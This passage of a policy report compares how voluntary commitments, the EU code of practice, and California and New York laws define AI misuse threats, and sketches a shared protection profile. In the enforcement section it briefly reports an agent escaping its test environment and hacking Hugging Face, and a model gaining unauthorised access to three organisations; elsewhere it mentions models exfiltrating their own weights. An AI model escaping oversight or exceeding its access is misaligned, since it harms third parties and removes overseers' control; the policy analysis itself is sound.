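Another set of voluntary commitments, the Dumfries House Principles, followed within a month. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them after King Charles III invited AI companies to a meeting in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia among the signers. Google has therefore signed one of the two autumn agreements, but the ten principles cover "responsible development" in general and do not supply the missing threat scope.

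### When rivals agree on what to leave out

A more specific agreement would raise a problem under competition law, which restricts agreements between competitors in the European Union and the United States. Companies compete partly on how safe their products are, so if six developers privately agreed not to defend against skilled attackers, each could save the expense without fear of losing customers to a safer rival.

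In a similar case, the European Commission found in 2021 that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded over a system that cleans diesel exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. The companies had agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. Each therefore knew that the others would not clean exhaust much better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total but did not fine Daimler, because it had revealed the collusion. Meeting the legal minimum on paper did not excuse the companies' agreement not to exceed it.

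The Commission told the companies that they could cooperate in some ways, such as standardising the opening through which drivers refill the tank. For AI developers, the corresponding distinction is between agreeing on how to test for a threat and agreeing to limit how much each will do about it. The Forum's cyber report does not appear to contain the second kind of agreement. It describes a gap that the members' frameworks already shared and calls for more work on several open questions. The Forum also states that it designed its information-sharing system to comply with competition law.

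Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, an agreement to set a standard will not normally restrict competition if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can get access to the standard on fair terms. An agreement that does not meet these conditions isn't automatically illegal, but the authorities will look more closely at its effects.

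A collaborative protection profile fits most of this fairly well. Its community follows the World Trade Organization's principles on openness and consensus, and vendors can sell products without claiming conformance. Exact conformance fits slightly less well because it gives no credit for extra protection, but vendors can still build and advertise stronger products. An AI profile would be legally safer if it set a minimum and let developers have additional protections tested, as the chip makers' profile does.

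The condition that compliance be voluntary is more of a problem for an AI profile, since voluntary compliance is the main weakness of the three AI agreements. Developers could avoid this problem by writing the profile together and leaving governments to make it compulsory through purchasing rules or legislation. This is roughly how the American government made the network device profile matter.

American law also favours open standards bodies. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to weigh the benefits of a body's standards against the harm to competition, and can limit the damages the body has to pay. To qualify, a body must be open, balance interests, follow due process, have an appeals procedure and decide by consensus. The Act does not protect the companies that take part, so they can still be liable if they misuse the process.

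In 1980, the National Fire Protection Association, which almost anybody could join, was considering whether its electrical code should allow plastic pipes for wiring as well as steel ones. Steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association, attend its annual meeting and vote against plastic, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the steel company that had organised much of this was not exempt from antitrust liability. If a group writing a profile for AI misuse decided its exclusions by a simple vote, a large developer could recruit voters in the same way. Open membership would not prevent this unless the rules also limited how many votes any one interest could have.

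## The European code of practice and United States state laws

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These are large-scale harms that a model's advanced capabilities make possible. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how a company can meet this duty. Signing is voluntary, but every signatory to the chapter must assess the same four risks, which makes the chapter the closest thing yet to a publicly negotiated threat scope for AI misuse.

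### Who drafted the code

The European Commission, which enforces these parts of the act through its AI Office, appointed independent experts to write the code. The safety chapter had three chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and six vice-chairs. They say on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they had nine months. They worked in three groups, which covered risk assessment, technical protections and governance, according to *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

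Thirteen experts wrote the whole code, which also has chapters on transparency and copyright, and more than 1,000 stakeholders gave input, according to HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*. The experts issued three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each. Developers could comment like everyone else and also had their own workshops with the chairs. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies better access than civil society.

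AI developers had no vote on the text, unlike vendors in an international technical community, so they could not have packed a meeting as the steel companies did. They could still influence it, because a voluntary code is of little use if the main developers refuse to sign. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reported that when the final text came out, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, invited companies to sign, describing the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs".

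### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The code calls these the specified systemic risks:

- **Weapons:** help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Cyber offence:** help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** help with distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.
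- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model.

Only the first three concern misuse, but even these go beyond most developers' own frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon signed the code, so they must assess these misuse risks even where their own frameworks leave them out. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025, but the code still requires it to assess manipulation while it remains a signatory. This probably explains why manipulation reappeared in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026.

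The code's definitions of weapons and cyber risks cover a model that either significantly lowers the barriers for malicious people or significantly increases the harm they can do. A developer that tested only whether its model helps novices make a nerve agent would therefore miss the second part of the definition. The code does not define "significantly."

Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four. They compile possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on past incidents, information about similar models and anything relevant from the AI Office or its scientific panel. They then consider where each risk comes from, how quickly it could develop and whether the damage is reversible, and decide which risks their model poses.

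This procedure lets the AI Office raise a new threat without reopening the code. But the office can only make developers consider the threat, and each developer decides whether to add it to its own list.

### What each developer fills in

| Part of the code | Fixed for every signatory | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | The four specified risks | Any others it identifies |
| People who misuse the model | Tests must match the skill of the attackers in the developer's scenarios | Which attackers appear in the scenarios |
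| People who steal the model | Capable criminal groups and insiders | Other attackers it expects, such as states |
| Acceptable risk | Measurable levels of capability for each specified risk, with a safety margin | Where the levels lie and how wide the margin is |
| Outside testing | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Which qualified evaluators to use |
| Disclosure | Full framework and model report to the AI Office | What to remove from any public summary |

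The scope is most precise about theft. Each signatory must write a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its protections are meant to stop, including non-state groups from outside the company. The glossary describes such a group as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major infrastructure for cyberattacks already in place but no existing access to the company. The code mentions a RAND report on protecting model weights as guidance, and the glossary's wording closely follows one of that report's attacker categories.

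The goal must also cover insiders. The code's examples include disgruntled employees, senior management, industrial spies, and a model that copies its own weights out of the company. Anthropic's exclusion of all sophisticated insiders, made two months before the code appeared, would be hard to justify under the code, although the code does not grade insiders by skill as it does outsiders.

The code's compulsory list of attackers does not include nation states. A developer must add any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do, but it decides which those are. Google DeepMind's security recommendation, which also leaves out nation states, almost exactly matches the code's minimum.

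For misuse, the code specifies nothing as exact as the ten professionals. It requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail. One signatory could base its scenario on a student making a nerve agent, and another on a trained chemist. The AI Office could challenge the student scenario as inadequate, but without a shared scenario it would have to argue the point with each developer separately.

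Two of the code's exemptions depend on other models. A developer need not follow the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little, but it also lets one company's release remove another's duty. A developer may also skip outside evaluation if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". A model that has not gone through the code's full risk assessment could still qualify as a reference if it was on the market before the chapter's publication and the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

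The developer's choices are only partly public. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework, a justification for accepting the risks, and the conditions under which that justification would fail. Those conditions resemble the assumptions in a security target. The developer publishes summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A buyer can generally learn more about a vendor's assumptions from the security target for a certified router than the public can learn about a developer's from these summaries.

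### What changed between drafts

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | On the list | On the list |
| Large-scale discrimination | On the list | An example to consider when looking for other risks |
| Automated AI research | On the list | A possible source of risk, mentioned under loss of control |

The contested removal was discrimination, which the third draft moved to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. Civil society groups objected that this made protection of fundamental rights optional. The final version partly reverses the change by requiring signatories to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but they may conclude that their model poses no systemic risk of that kind. A reasonable argument for the removal is that the act defines systemic risk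 by reference to the most advanced capabilities, and much older software can discriminate too. The code doesn't record who asked for the change, so a reader can't tell how much this argument influenced it.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also dropped key performance indicators, and according to its introduction, the final code was not expected to include any. The experts strengthened the reporting commitments instead. The number of commitments on systemic risk then fell from 16 in that draft to 10 in the final chapter. The lower count alone is weak evidence that the code was softened, because one commitment can absorb several others.

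HackerOne, a participant that sells security testing and runs programmes that pay people to find flaws ("bug bounties"), has described its success in influencing the code. It recommended bug bounties, red teaming (simulated attacks) and procedures for reporting vulnerabilities. The final code contains all three, and requires bounties and red teaming "as appropriate". HackerOne stood to gain, but these are also normal practices at software companies. Its example shows that commercial interests can add requirements to a shared text as well as remove them.

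### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories on 1 August. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

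Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It therefore accepted the common list of risks but must show another way that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

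A provider that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the law and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, must demonstrate compliance by other means. The Commission promised to concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, which makes enforcement more predictable for them. As a non-signatory, Meta can propose its own way to assess systemic risks, and the AI Office must then decide whether it is good enough.

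### Enforcement by December 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It can also restrict a model's availability and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

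The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, who represents such companies, thought the tone had changed from the cooperative approach before August.

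In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about outside evaluation, security and monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays the details from Euronews. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

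These cases may be a poor test of the misuse list, since no person directed the models to attack those organisations. Lawyers also dispute whether the act covers models that escape during testing (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The code is clearer on this point because its signatories, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release.

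Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that the AI Office can obtain a developer's evidence, but developers still largely decide what "safe" means, which result counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these decisions visible without dictating them. Like the list of remaining threats in a certification report, the taxonomy would inform outsiders but put little direct pressure on a developer.

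The enforcement steps reported by early December consisted of questions. The Commission is also preparing for long cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years.

### California's SB 53

California instead put its list in a statute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, making California the first state with a law specifically about frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents.

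The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), as the law is formally called, defines catastrophic risk with numbers. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

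- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The statute then excludes risks from three sources: information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind, lawful activity by the federal government, and a model combined with other software, if the model did not contribute materially to the harm.

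The statute's wording on public information is better than the comparable clauses in developers' frameworks because a developer cannot use a competitor's poor safeguards to narrow this part of its legal scope. The statute excludes only information that is available from sources other than AI models. If a model provides a nerve agent recipe, this does not count against its developer when the recipe is also in a library book, but it does when the only other source is a competitor's chatbot.

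California's numerical threshold is also much lower than some voluntary ones. A weapon likely to kill 500 people could fall below OpenAI's threshold but would be well above California's. However, the California law leaves out manipulation, and each developer still sets its own capability thresholds for deciding whether its model could pose a catastrophic risk.

### How the legislature changed its list

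The legislature's first attempt, SB 1047, covered more than SB 53. Its definition of critical harm included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and convened a working group, whose report became the basis for SB 53. A California Assembly committee's analysis described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor".

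An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people and required outside audits from 2030, according to another California Assembly analysis. The final law lowered the threshold to more than 50 people and dropped the audit requirement, so it covers smaller disasters but relies more on developers' own reports.

A legislature can bind companies that would never have agreed to its list of risks. Meta could decline the European code but not a Californian statute. The public can also compare versions of a bill and see which governor vetoed it. The European code offers less information to anyone trying to learn why discrimination was removed from its list.

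The disadvantage is that only another statute can change the definition of catastrophic risk. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but it is not required to do so for catastrophic risk. A threat that the legislature missed in 2025 may stay out of the definition for a long time, even if the department notices it.

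### New York's RAISE Act and federal pre-emption

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed a crime without meaningful human intervention. When another person's actions led to the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor and it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the result. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

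Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. The 2026 amendments removed the bar on release and largely adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the threshold of more than 50 people. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and added an oversight office. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

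Developers benefit from having one definition in both states, but New York also copied the gaps in California's list. Two independent lists would have been a better check on each other.

The federal government could still override both laws. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so overriding these laws would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. California's *SB 53* itself overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

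### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a criminal with modest hacking skills persuades an AI model to find a weakness in a hospital's remote login and write ransomware. The criminal chooses the target, runs the program and demands payment. The hospital loses its patient records and turns ambulances away for a week, three patients die, and the recovery costs $90 million.

In a variation, the criminal gives an AI agent a general instruction to extort money from hospitals and stops watching. The agent breaks into a company that supplies software to forty hospitals and shuts them all down at once, and more than 50 people die or are seriously injured.

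| | European code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The criminal directs an attack on one hospital | Within cyber offence, if the model's help is significant and could spread to large-scale attacks | Outside: a person directs the attack | Outside, in the bill as passed and as amended |
| The agent attacks forty hospitals unsupervised | Within cyber offence | Within scope, if the risk was foreseeable and material | As amended, like California; as passed, only at 100 people or $1 billion |

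The state laws leave out the first attack mainly because a person directs it. The definition depends on how much harm was foreseeable, not how many people died. Even if such an attack could foreseeably kill 200 people, the cyber part of the definition would not apply while the criminal was directing it. A summary of the law can easily omit this condition. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* lists the relevant capability as the ability to "conduct a cyber attack", without mentioning human oversight.

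Criminal law does not fully justify the gap, because it deals with hackers mostly after an attack and does not require developers to make their models less helpful to them. SB 1047 would have covered precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure, so the legislature had already drafted a provision for this threat. The narrower law saves developers the work of showing how they prevent it, which makes the omission look convenient, whatever the legislators intended.

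California counts harm from a "single incident", and a court might have to decide whether the second attack is one. A break-in at one supplier that shuts down forty hospitals probably qualifies, but forty separate break-ins over a month might not.

The European code is broader, but it does not necessarily stop either attack. A developer has to assess cyber offence before release and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. It might set its danger threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended network unaided, and judge that helping someone attack a poorly protected hospital falls below it. It would have to justify that judgment to the AI Office. After an attack, the developer would have to report its model's involvement within five days of learning about a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

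## A shared misuse profile for frontier AI, worked through

The European code and the state laws name harms, but they let each developer choose which attackers it tests against. A protection profile could specify both the harms and the attackers. The Common Criteria community has started to work on AI, though on a different problem.

On 3 February 2026, ISO/IEC began project AWI 26160 to adapt the standard to products with AI functions. A working group has prepared a draft. According to the ISO/IEC abstract, the project will provide notes on how the existing assurance requirements, and the steps evaluators follow, apply to AI. The group is also considering a new class of functional requirements. The abstract does not mention misuse.

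At the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome on 1 October 2026, speakers presented a modular protection profile for systems that use machine learning. The abstract, ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), describes vulnerability analysis and conventional penetration testing. The tests focus on AI-specific assets taken from prEN 18282, a draft European cybersecurity standard. ICCC's *Everything AI and Common Criteria*, the announcement of a panel at the same conference, lists the manipulation of training data and the exploitation of flaws in learning algorithms as examples of AI risk. It also states that current evaluation methods may not fully capture the security of AI systems.

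All of this work concerns attacks on the AI system. Someone who gets a normally working chatbot to write ransomware has not attacked the chatbot. Jailbreaks are a borderline case because they defeat a safeguard inside the system. Penetration testers could look for them if the profile counted that safeguard as an asset, but the profile would still not settle which harms the safeguard must prevent. The new class of requirements could still help the writers of a misuse profile, who would need fixed wording for requirements on refusals and account monitoring.

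### When the attacker is a paying customer

If a pharmacy chain's router fails, the chain suffers, so it has a reason to read the security target before it buys. With AI misuse, the harm falls on third parties. A company that pays for a chatbot loses nothing when another customer uses the same chatbot to attack a hospital, and the hospital may never have dealt with the developer. Chip makers probably accepted a demanding list of threats because banks would lose money on cloned cards. No AI customer has the same incentive as the banks, and some would pay for weaker safeguards because safeguards also get in the way of legitimate work. Somebody therefore has to represent the potential victims when a group writes the profile.

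The attacker may also have a valid account and a paid subscription. The Windows 2000 profile assumed that authorised users cooperate, and the USB profile excluded attacks by a colleague who knows the passphrase. A misuse profile can't do either, because the authorised user is the main threat, and logins and encryption are little help against them. The service has to infer users' intent from their requests, even though a security tester and a burglar may ask for the same thing.

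A misuse profile should exclude a threat only if it identifies someone else who can deal with it. A router profile can assume that the router is kept in a locked room, because the buyer can read that assumption and lock the door. But an AI profile that assumed users obey the terms of service would be relying on the attacker to follow the rules, and one that assumed hospitals keep their software up to date would be relying on people who have never heard of the profile.

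### An illustrative ESR

The following outline is an illustration, and no technical community has proposed it. It covers one class of product, general-purpose models that a developer runs on its own servers and offers through an interface with safeguards.

| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Use cases | The public chats with the model; businesses build products on it; it works as an agent with a browser and programming tools; vetted professionals get fuller access |
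| What the profile protects | The lives and health of people outside the service; hospitals, power and water; other people's computers, data and money |
| Attacker's access | Several paid accounts, some under false names; many separate conversations; published jailbreaks; the attacker's own tools. No access to the weights |
| Attacker's ability | From a novice to a team of ten professionals with several months and €1 million |
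| Boundary | The model, its standing instructions, classifiers, account checks and monitoring, on every route by which customers reach the model |

The upper limit on attackers' ability comes from the European code, which uses a similar team to describe people who might steal a model. The boundary includes every route so that developers can't leave any out of the evaluation, as vendors of network devices can with a management console or an awkward function. A developer that runs a programme with relaxed safeguards for vetted professionals would have to submit it for testing too.

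The ESR would then set five requirements:

- For each listed threat, the service must not give the attacker significant help beyond what sources other than AI models provide.
- The safeguards must hold when an attacker spreads a request over many conversations or accounts.
- The developer must look for attempts at misuse and close the accounts responsible.
- The developer must accept reports of jailbreaks and fix serious ones by a deadline.
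- The developer must repeat the tests when it changes the model, the safeguards or the rules on access.

The comparison with non-AI sources follows California's statute. The fourth requirement is mandatory, unlike its counterpart in the network device profile.

| Exclusion | Reason | Who deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model's weights | It calls for different protections | A separate security profile |
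| Misuse by the developer's own staff | Some staff can switch off the safeguards | The same security profile |
| Models that people download | The developer cannot monitor or withdraw them | A separate profile with the same threats |
| Harm that a model does without anyone directing it | There is no human attacker to imitate | Separate tests of the model's behaviour |
| Attackers stronger than the team of ten | Testers cannot yet imitate them reliably | Governments; the exclusion expires after a year |

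The last exclusion is the weakest. Its justification, that nobody has a good test, is close to OpenAI's reasoning for removing persuasion, and a developer could use it to avoid work indefinitely. When the exclusion expires, the group must defend it again or drop it. The first three exclusions also depend on profiles that nobody has written, so nobody has taken on those threats yet.

### How the voting rule decides the scope

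The outline still lacks its list of threats. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, write the list together, starting from eight candidate threats. Each votes only for the threats its own safety framework already covers.

| Threat | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A novice seeks a chemical weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. A novice seeks a biological weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. A trained chemist or biologist seeks a weapon | Yes | Yes | No |
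| 4. A skilled team seeks unknown software flaws | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5. An unskilled criminal seeks ransomware | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Someone seeks a radiological weapon | Yes | No | No |
| 7. Someone plans to manipulate an election | No | Yes | No |
| 8. Someone plans fraud on a huge scale | No | No | Yes |

If the vote must be unanimous, the profile contains three threats (1, 2 and 5). If two votes out of three are enough, it contains five (1 to 5). If one vote is enough, it contains all eight. The developers, their opinions and the evidence are the same in each case.

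The unanimous list is shorter than any of the three companies' own lists, and none of them has to do anything new to meet it. It would still make their claims easier to compare. Under the two-thirds rule, B has to add threat 4 and C threat 3, while A's work on radiological weapons drops out of the shared scope. Under the one-vote rule, A adds two threats, and B and C add three each.

The longest list may not be the best. If one vote is enough to add a threat, B could propose one that only B knows how to test for, to burden its competitors. Starting with all eight threats and letting two votes remove any of them still leaves the same five, because B and C remove the sixth, A and C the seventh, and A and B the eighth.

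Adding other voters makes a bigger difference. Suppose a government, a testing laboratory and an association of hospitals join, and all three support the full list. If a threat needs four of the six votes, every threat passes, because threats 6 to 8 now have four votes each. But if the laboratory, which earns its fees from developers, votes with most of them, threats 6 to 8 get three votes each and fail. If the vote must be unanimous, adding these voters leaves the list at three threats.

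A Common Criteria community may decide by consensus or by vote, and the rule its members choose may largely determine the scope before anyone has discussed a threat. A safer rule would keep every candidate threat backed by evidence unless the group publishes a finding that the threat is unlikely or that a named party deals with it. That would also make it harder for competitors to agree privately to leave a threat out, which competition law may forbid.

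### How a safety case would cite the profile

Suppose Cedar, a hypothetical AI developer, wants to show that its service meets the profile with threats 1 to 5. Its safety case could have five parts:

1. The claim that a stated version of the service, with stated settings, meets version 1.0 of the profile.
2. The profile's threats, attackers and exclusions, which Cedar cites without changing them.
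3. Evidence for each threat.
4. Any threats that Cedar has added, such as election manipulation, with separate evidence.
5. The events that would end the claim, such as a new model or a serious jailbreak that Cedar has not fixed by the deadline.

Cedar can no longer test only novices and call the service safe against chemical misuse, because threat 3 requires evidence about trained chemists. The second part of the safety case is the same for every developer, so readers can spend their time on the evidence.

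The profile must also specify how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose it allows the service to raise trained chemists' success rate on a harmless stand-in task by less than 10 percentage points. Cedar recruits 30 chemists. Half use the service, and the other half use only search engines and textbooks. Three of the 15 chemists in each group succeed, which looks like proof that the service gives no help.

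It is much weaker than that. With a success rate of 20% in both groups, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 15), or about 15 percentage points. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is 1.645 times that, so the service could be raising the success rate by as much as 24 points. Cedar would need about 90 chemists in each group to bring the limit below 10 points. If the profile allowed an increase of 20 points instead, 22 in each group would be enough.

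A developer could therefore save money by arguing for a looser limit without changing the list of threats. If the profile fixes the limit and the group sizes, that argument happens in public and the result applies to every developer. If Cedar sets them itself, its safety case can cite the same threat as another developer's but assume a very different limit and group sizes.

### Would the industry dilute the list?

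The American nuclear industry has a well-documented precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a "design basis threat", which describes the number, training, weapons and tactics of the attackers that every commercial nuclear power plant must protect itself against. The NRC revised it in April 2003 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC made the changes.

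The NRC's threat analysts wrote a draft based on intelligence about terrorist attacks worldwide. In January 2003 they sent it to the plants' owners, other federal agencies and state authorities. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, objected to several items.

| Item in the draft | The industry's objection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A large vehicle bomb | Improbable, and some sites lacked the land to keep vehicles far enough away | The analysts reduced it to the size the industry proposed |
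| Certain weapons | One would make existing bullet shields obsolete; another would cost up to $7 million per site at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards | The analysts removed several, and the commissioners then removed two more |
| A violent insider | $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, and $5 million a year for staff | It stayed, but plants could reduce the likelihood through background checks and similar measures |

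NRC officials told GAO that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence, not from the objections, and GAO did not show otherwise. But to save time, the analysts had been collecting the industry's cost estimates while still assessing the threat. GAO concluded that this made it look as if the industry's view of what was feasible had shaped the list.

The commissioners' removal of two weapons is harder to defend. The analysts had reported that one had been found in weapons caches in the United States, and that the other was readily available and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. One commissioner classed both as weapons of an "enemy of the United States", which plants need not defend against. The NRC had adopted that exemption in 1967 because of a possible Cuban attack on a Florida plant, and had no explicit criteria for applying it to a terrorist's weapon. An AI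 profile that excluded "state actors" without defining them could have the same problem, since a developer could call any skilled group a state actor.

The industry's objections probably weakened the draft, but plants still had to prepare for more attackers, more weapons and a larger bomb than before, and the new list applied to all 65 sites. If each owner had written its own list, the sites without room for vehicle barriers could have left out vehicle bombs.

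GAO recommended that someone other than the threat analysts collect the industry's comments, and that the commissioners write down criteria for what a private guard force cannot reasonably defend against. The NRC later changed its procedure to keep the analysts away from industry feedback in the early stages, and GAO closed the first recommendation as implemented.

A group writing an AI profile could have government analysts draft the list of threats from incidents and test results before developers commented. Developers would send their cost estimates to people who hadn't drafted the list, and those people could remove a threat only under published criteria. Developers would still have influence, but anyone could see when a threat was excluded because of cost.

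### Minimums and slow revisions

A shared minimum can discourage developers from doing more. The NRC tests nuclear plants with mock attacks in which the attackers may use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat, so a plant can pass every exercise without anyone learning how it would cope with one extra attacker. The commissioners approved harder exercises, but only for plants that volunteered and had clearly beaten the first two mock attacks. A minimum does not stop everyone from doing more, however. One site GAO visited had installed electronic detection equipment on its outer perimeter without being required to.

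An AI profile could reduce the problem by dropping exact conformance and using the chip makers' looser rule, under which Cedar would get credit for testing election manipulation. Testers could also spend a fixed share of their time on attacks outside the list. Their findings would not cause a developer to fail, but the group would have to consider them for the next edition. Some developers would still do only the minimum. That is a loss if they would otherwise have done more, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both narrowed their own scopes when nothing outside the company set a minimum.

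Slow revision is a more serious problem. The NRC's staff reviewed the threat to nuclear plants every six months, yet the commission revised the design basis threat only twice between the late 1970s and early 2006. It issued the second revision 19 months after the September 2001 attacks, and plants had until October 2004 to comply. The commissioners then expected a period of "regulatory stability" so that plants could adjust. In 2005, Congress ordered another revision, which was to consider several teams of attackers entering at different points, and a vehicle bomb combined with another assault. The Congressional Research Service (2006) expected the final rules in May 2007.

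A three-year wait would be too long for AI, since a model can gain a dangerous ability between one version and the next. The NRC tightened security at plants before 2004 by issuing separate orders soon after the attacks, with stricter rules on physical access, training and guards' working hours. An AI profile could have a similar emergency procedure. A small group of government experts could add a threat at once, and the addition would lapse after six months unless the full group confirmed it. Current jailbreaks and attack techniques would go in a separate catalogue, as attack methods do for chips.

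This would still be slower than a company changing its own policy in an afternoon. Developers should therefore be able to add threats at any time, but removing one from the shared list should require the full procedure.

### Would published exclusions help attackers?

A public list of exclusions might tell criminals where to look. The NRC dealt with this by publishing only a general description, which mentions several well-trained attackers with hand-carried weapons and help from an insider. The exact numbers and weapons are confidential. GAO noted that this secrecy made it hard for the NRC to reassure people who doubted the plants were safe.

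An AI profile could separate public from confidential information in a similar way. The public needs to know which harms and attackers are in scope and who is responsible for the rest, but not the test questions, the jailbreaks that still work or the particular chemicals that a service handles badly. Publishing the broad exclusions tells attackers little, because a paying user can discover many gaps by trying the service. A hospital cannot safely test for gaps this way, so without the published exclusions it would have no way to learn that nobody is dealing with a threat to it.

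Somebody outside the group should also review the confidential part. GAO wrote a classified version of its report with the details it could not publish, so Congress had an independent opinion on both the secret list and the public one. The chip industry's confidential catalogue has no obvious equivalent to this outside review.

### Products that change and developers that stay away

Frontier models change so quickly that the product class may not stay the same for long. A profile for text-only chatbots would have become outdated once the same models could browse websites and run programs. The illustrative ESR therefore defines the class by who runs the model and how people reach it, not by what the model can do. The nuclear rules similarly describe the attackers and leave each site to design defences that suit its land and buildings.

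This helps only up to a point, because a new ability can create a threat that nobody listed, and the group would have to rewrite some requirements if customers began running part of a service on their own computers. Add-on modules, such as one for agents' tools, would let the group revise one part at a time, though the network device community has been slow to update its modules.

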